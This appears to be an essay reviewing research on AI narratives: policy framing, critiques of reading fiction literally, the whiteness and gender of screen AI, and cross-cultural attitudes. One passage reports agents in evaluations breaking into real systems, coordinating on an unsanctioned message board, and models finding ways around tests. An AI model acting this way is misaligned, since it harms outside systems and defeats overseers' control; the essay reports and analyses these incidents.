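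In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. They conclude that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

### Risk narratives in government

According to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is less clear what difference the stories made.

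Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare manifestos from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt or strictly limit its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities, who should be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions make the future look predetermined and reduce the range of policies people consider.

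They also summarise two larger studies of policy documents. Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that different groups framed the problem in conflicting ways and disagreed with lawmakers about how to regulate AI. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, but support different national plans.

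So governments and the people who lobby them do tell stories about AI. But none of these studies shows that officials would have written a different law without a particular story, and Oldenburg and Papyshev picked only one text per camp. The manifestos also aren't fiction, though in their account Andreessen associates his critics' views with *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator*. Apparently a frightening film can also work against the fear it depicts by making caution look silly.

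### "Decades if not centuries away"

Whether the stories mislead depends on what the technology can do. Cave, Dihal and their co-authors see a "disconnect" between prevalent AI narratives and actual AI. The Royal Society report says many narratives focus on a very small part of AI research or on matters "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality".

Eight years later, this still looks reasonable for living forever, but not for machines that pursue a goal in ways their makers didn't intend. Models were already finding ways around their tests in 2024, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

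In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in its "Brief independent investigation" (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic, in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

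These two machines each found a way out of a test. One used it to fetch the text it was supposed to fetch, and the other to do what would earn a good score. Finding a way out sounds like something from a film, but they behaved much more like the pancake-flinging robot in Recchia's chapter than like Radius, who wanted to be a master.

Both cases fall far short of existential risk, and OpenAI called o1's behaviour benign. But they suggest that the 2018 report was too confident about the timescale. Its criticism of portrayals that give AI a body has held up better, since neither model needed one.

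### Hermann and Heffernan on reading fiction literally

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, thinks it is a mistake to treat science fiction as a forecast. Films tell human dramas, so their machines have whatever abilities the plot needs. Ava in *Ex Machina* has to seem human because the audience, like the young man who falls for her, must stop thinking of her as a robot. The drama need not be about technology. Data, the android in *Star Trek* who wins his freedom at a trial, stands for what it means to be accepted as an equal. HAL 9000 can stand for organisations that blame human error because they can't admit their own flaws.

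Hermann thinks the trouble starts when people take these characters literally. They imagine that machines have intentions and overlook the people who design, run and profit from them. In her view, the real risks are scoring, nudging, discrimination, exploitation and surveillance by governments and companies.

Her account of how films work is convincing. Her warning about overlooking people also applies to the o1 test, since people designed the test and left the opening the model used. Her list of risks has aged less well. It covers what people do to one another with AI but leaves out AI agents that do things their makers didn't intend. Agents can do this without being conscious or having a humanoid body.

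In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) goes further and argues that the idea of existential risk from AI itself came from reading fiction literally. Her main evidence is Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control as they do in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's novel is a satire in which people destroy 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and take over, after arguing for several years about whether to spare a mangle, a device for wringing out laundry. Butler later said he was making fun of a bad analogy between machines and living things.

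Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Heffernan follows the idea from Turing and Good to the transhumanists, who hope to enhance humans through technology, and then to the heads of AI companies and research institutes with billionaire backers. She thinks true believers' fear of rogue machines is an unconscious substitute for facing the social and environmental damage their industry does.

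The passage Heffernan quotes from Turing doesn't support this very well. Before he mentions Butler, Turing gives his reasons: machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. *Erewhon* illustrates a conclusion he has already argued for. Heffernan shows that Turing and Good had fiction in mind, but not that they would have lacked the idea without it. Even if they did get the idea from a novel, it could still be true. Her claim about unconscious motives is also very hard to test.

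### Judging the argument without the films

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he objected to people who answer any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that storytellers choose events because they make a good story, so the events aren't evidence of what is likely. People know that a film is made up, he wrote, but they still reason from it as though it were a historical case, and this keeps them from considering other possibilities.

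Yudkowsky and Hermann therefore agree that films aren't forecasts, although Yudkowsky worries about the kind of machine that Hermann considers a distraction. If Skynet isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, a warning can't be dismissed because it resembles Skynet, and anyone who rejects the case for existential risk has to find a fault in the argument.

Experts do argue about the case itself. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligence would take hugely complex software that stays free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has made. Yann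 LeCun, an AI researcher, expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much like spam filters.

Either of them could be wrong, but neither argument depends on a film. A film might still have influenced which forecasts a guest finds believable. Koçak and colleagues can't detect that because they analyse only what people say.

Cave and Dihal are closer to Hermann than to Heffernan. Hermann cites them for the idea that AI narratives reflect hopes and fears about the technology, which she contrasts with reading the stories as metaphors. But Dihal also reads the robot revolt metaphorically, as a story about slavery. Heffernan criticises their 2019 paper for combining fiction with non-fiction and losing the difference between them. This seems fair, because a satirical novel and a company's forecast may express the same fear, but only the forecast is supposed to be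 true.

Unlike Heffernan, Cave and Dihal don't dismiss the fear of powerful machines as a product of fiction. In "Scary Robots", Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as robots will think about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms. They say that whether a narrative is extreme "depends on one's standpoint", because experts disagree widely about what AI could do. They call four of their eight survey statements extreme, including those about living forever and having a perfect friend. Judging by the scores they give, the four don't include the mildly worded statement about an uprising.

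## Whose stories are told, and how do they differ across cultures?

Who tells the stories may also affect which dangers seem extreme. Cave and Dihal argue that the best-known stories come from a narrow group. According to the publisher's description of *Imagining AI* (2023), Hollywood stories dominate how people see AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, and a "disproportionately white, male, US-based elite" shapes much of the technology. If so, dangers that mainly affect people outside this group will get less attention than the ones the group worries about.

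### Why AI is usually white

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that Western culture portrays intelligent machines as White. They use "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, and they think most portrayals of AI are one or both.

Cave and Dihal begin with evidence that people see race in machines. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tinted pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of White and Black people, then asked participants what race the robot was. Depending on the experiment, between 53% and 70% named the race that matched the tint, although they could have answered "does not apply". Other experiments used a video game in which players were supposed to shoot only armed targets. Players showed a bias against robots with a Black skin tone similar to the bias against Black people.

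So people can treat a robot's colour as a race. For the separate claim that most AI is portrayed as White, Cave and Dihal mostly give examples from humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images, and film and television. Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has a White woman's face. A former Apple employee who worked on Siri recalled asking his boss about African American English, and the boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market". White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava in *Ex Machina* and all the replicants in *Blade Runner*, and a White actor voices HAL 9000. Only recent series with many androids, such as *Westworld*, have a mix of ethnicities.

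For the stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches in April 2020. The top results for "artificial intelligence" included two pictures of White human hands and two of white humanoid robots. That is a tiny sample, and the robots may be white simply because many household appliances are. One of the sources they quote also says that most humanlike robots look "Asian or Caucasian", which isn't quite the same finding. Their film examples are more convincing, because casting a human actor means choosing someone of a particular race.

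The simplest explanation for why intelligent machines are often portrayed as White is that White designers and film-makers treat White as the default and don't notice they have chosen it. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because White writers have readily given aliens other races. For example, Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype.

Cave and Dihal suggest that people imagine AI as White because of what they expect it to be good at. For centuries Europeans claimed intelligence, professional competence and authority for themselves, so a culture that inherited those claims will imagine a clever, powerful machine as White. This might explain why White actors play the rebels in *Blade Runner*, even though its plot follows a slave revolt. Cave and Dihal think a White audience can't imagine being surpassed by Black machines.

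Cave and Dihal also suggest that White robot servants appeal to people who want a life of ease without the people of colour who have often done the work. This is harder to reconcile than they admit with their previous explanation, that machines are portrayed as White because they are superior. Each explanation could be true of different machines, but a theory that predicts both White masters and White servants is hard to prove wrong.

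Cave and Dihal suggest that these portrayals may do harm by reinforcing the prejudice they come from and influencing who gets hired to build AI. The portrayals may also place machines above marginalised people in a social hierarchy, which could matter when officials trust an automated decision over a person's word. And they may direct concern towards White professionals' jobs and away from people whom AI is more likely to harm. Cave and Dihal measured none of these effects and say all of them need further investigation.

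Worrying about professionals' jobs is more reasonable than it was in 2020, because AI agents now do long pieces of skilled software work. But a newspaper can still give too much space to lawyers and too little to people whose benefits depend on an algorithm.

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, responded that researchers need to study whiteness together with gender, and that whiteness takes many forms. The Terminator and Ava are both White, but their makers plainly had different fantasies in mind. Cave and Dihal reply in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, since White people and White machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. Researchers could test this by counting roles, which would be more useful than listing more examples.

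Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects more bluntly that the automation of mathematics and logic, rather than racism or colonialism, is the essence of AI. That may be true of the technology, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people picture it.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) gives a related explanation for the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He starts with Aristotle, who thought that people with more reason should rule and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. From the seventeenth century, Europeans used the same argument to justify taking other people's land. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life.

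American psychologists later gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He eventually admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

Cave argues that people raised in a culture where the clever claim a right to rule will naturally expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. He thinks this also helps explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed in 2016, the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. Their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose. Other people "might be less concerned" because people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

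The survey at the University of Bologna gives some reason to doubt this last suggestion. More women than men worried about an uprising, although this ideology ranked women lower, which is the opposite of what Cave's suggestion implies. But a survey of one university can't settle the matter.

A bigger problem is that a machine with the ability to take over could do so without any right to rule. Colonised peoples lost their land because the invaders had better weapons and ships, among other advantages, and they would have lost it whatever the invaders believed about intelligence. Someone who rejects the whole ideology could still see colonial history as a reason to worry about meeting a more capable power.

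Cave's criticism of how AI researchers talk about intelligence is more relevant to the danger of AI. He objects to a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence. Intelligence tests don't measure leadership, charisma or creativity, so a machine that excels at tests might still be bad at gaining power. But people who warn about superintelligence usually mean more by intelligence than a high test score, including the ability to persuade and plan.

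Cave doesn't conclude that the fear is groundless. In *AI vs IQ*, a book review, he writes that he "used to be a sceptic" about a sudden leap in machine intelligence, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around the idea.

### Who makes AI on screen?

For *Who makes AI?* (2023), Cave and Dihal, with their colleagues Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, studied the gender of AI researchers in the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020. They found 116 researchers in 86 of the films. Nine of the researchers (8%) were women.

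The University of Cambridge counts eight of these women and says that four were inferior or subservient to men. The first was Frau Farbissina, who makes the "Fembots" in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers: International Man of Mystery*. Women hold about 22% of AI jobs today, so they are even scarcer in the films than in the industry. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a century of films against today's workforce, but the gap is so large that choosing a few different films wouldn't have closed it.

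The films' effect on viewers is a matter of interpretation. In a report with case studies of *Iron Man*, *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues connect such portrayals to gender stereotypes and argue that films present AI as the work of lone male geniuses. They worry that this discourages women from entering the field. That is plausible, but counting characters can't show whether the films led anyone to choose another career.

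Stories about lone geniuses may also affect which dangers people notice. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, is one man's project, so the obvious lesson is to beware of arrogant inventors. Real AI systems come from companies with investors, competitors and thousands of staff, where a modest, sensible engineer can do dangerous work because the firm is in a hurry.

### Stories from the rest of the world

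From 2018 to 2022 Cave and Dihal looked beyond Hollywood in the Global AI Narratives project, which studied how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI and what influences their views. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists three funders: DeepMind Ethics & Society, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. The first was part of DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company with an obvious interest in how the public sees AI. Still, the resulting book doesn't look like company publicity, since one of its 25 chapters, Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", criticises the power that Western technology companies have over the continent.

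Birhane's subject also shows that stories from elsewhere can describe different dangers. In *R.U.R.* the danger comes from the product, but a country that imports its AI may be in danger because it depends on a foreign firm, even if the firm's product works exactly as intended.

Other chapters cover stories that few English speakers will know. Ho and Hoang (2024), in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, highlight the android hero of the Italian comic *Ranxerox*, who represents a 1977 youth movement that rejected middle-class values. They also mention "The Rooster Prince" by the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu. Its three laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety, whereas Asimov's were mainly about preventing harm. Ho and Hoang praise the book's range and fear that Western stories will crowd out the others.

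### Japan and the friendly robot

People who contrast Japan with the West usually mention Astro Boy, the robot child created by the comic artist Osamu Tezuka. A scientist, Dr Tenma, builds him to replace a dead son, much as Descartes replaces his daughter in the legend. The legend's automaton is thrown into the sea, but Astro Boy becomes a hero who fights for peace. According to Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, the friendly robot goes back to mechanical dolls that served tea, and a poem by Kobayashi Issa about one of these dolls shows only cooperation between the living and the mechanical.

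A popular explanation is that in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, objects can have spirits, so robots don't seem strange. In an interview published by the Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB), one expert calls this simplistic, but he does think Japanese and European people react differently to robots. A developer had told him that Japanese visitors mostly enjoy playing with a robot, while Europeans try to prove as quickly as possible that it isn't really intelligent.

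*Imagining AI* complicates the contrast. In their chapter on Japan, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White describe engineers who want to give robots *kokoro*, or heart, and examine the politics of presenting this as something that sets Japan apart. Their earlier article, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, compares two fields that try to build emotion into technology, one developed by Japanese engineers in the 1980s and the other by researchers in Europe and North America in the 1990s. So the wish for a machine that responds to feelings isn't unique to Japan.

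Šabanović (2014) reached a similar conclusion from interviews and observation, finding that Japanese roboticists appeal to their culture to justify their research and win social acceptance for it. One of her cases is PARO, a seal-like robot. If engineers use tradition to promote robots, then robots aren't popular simply because of tradition.

The products also raise familiar worries. Anthropology News describes Azumi Hikari, an animated hologram from 2016 that offers company to people who don't have, or don't want, a human companion. She resembles Olimpia, the automaton a man falls in love with in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman". The article also mentions Pepper, a humanoid robot introduced by the Japanese company SoftBank in 2014. "The Whiteness of AI" includes Pepper among its white robots, but its explanation, based on the racial attitudes of the English-speaking West, fits a Japanese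 company's robot rather badly.

### Why some Chinese thinkers are less alarmed

Bing Song wrote a chapter on Chinese philosophy for the book. In a separate article, *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts.

Big Think points out that early followers of these schools often disapproved of machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a gardener refuses a device for drawing water because he believes people who use machines develop machine hearts. Old traditions contain so much that later writers can find support in them for either approving or disapproving of machines.

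openDemocracy offers a more recent explanation, that Chinese optimism about AI is rooted in the fear of falling behind. Its evidence includes Liang Qichao's unfinished novel *The Future of New China*, from the beginning of the twentieth century. Liang was living in exile after a failed reform movement and imagined China as a superpower to persuade readers that science and technology mattered. In Cave and Dihal's terms, this is a hope for dominance, but the fear behind it is of other countries rather than of machines.

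### Is the fear of uprising universal?

Cave and Dihal's argument about the capable servant should apply wherever people want machines to work for them. The plot in which the servant turns dangerous has certainly spread across cultures. Anton Pervushin, in his chapter on Soviet science fiction, treats the evil robot and the funny robot as the two main types, and Indian audiences have seen robots turn dangerous in the film *Robot* (2010). But audiences who know the plot may not all find it equally frightening.

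Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. They adapted four of Cave and Dihal's narratives to weapons and asked which had most influenced people's thinking about AI. Dominance came first in every country. Uprising came second in France, India and the United States but had little influence in Japan. In Japan, 34% of respondents said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

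This counts only mildly against the idea that uprising is everyone's main fear. Japanese respondents were also the most likely to answer "unsure", and Bode and colleagues note that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys. In their own words, many respondents in all four countries worried about AI escaping control or about people using it maliciously. The original scheme doesn't include malicious use.

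### Do attitudes follow the stories?

Ipsos polls cited by Bode and colleagues don't fit the idea that stories determine attitudes, which would predict that Japan is relaxed about military robots and the United States is frightened of them. In the 2020 poll, about 59% of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, slightly more than the 55% of Americans who did. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56%, even though the local films that Indians named most often in Bode and colleagues' own survey echo the uprising plot. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named local works, mostly films, when asked about other stories of AI in war.

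Japan's history since 1945 probably explains Japanese respondents' answers better than its comics do. Some mentioned the country's pacifist constitution, and others wrote that there should be no war. That history may also have shaped Astro Boy, so the story and the attitude could share a cause.

Attitudes to civilian AI also differ. A study co-written by Daigo Misaki and summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that Chinese respondents placed less importance on controlling AI, and more on connecting with it, than European Americans did. The researchers attribute this to different ideas about how people relate to their surroundings. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups. Since African Americans and European Americans have grown up with many of the same films, something besides films must account for the difference between them.

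Income is one possible explanation. Bode and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa tended to trust AI more. These countries don't share a storytelling tradition, but all four are emerging economies, where people may expect to gain more from new technology. Trust in government could also matter, because someone who expects the state to control AI companies has less reason to fear them. The survey can't separate these explanations because its researchers didn't ask about income or trust in government, and they made no claim about causes.

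Bode and colleagues ran their survey in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when most respondents would have known conversational AI mainly from simple voice assistants and films. Experience of the technology may have changed people's answers since then.
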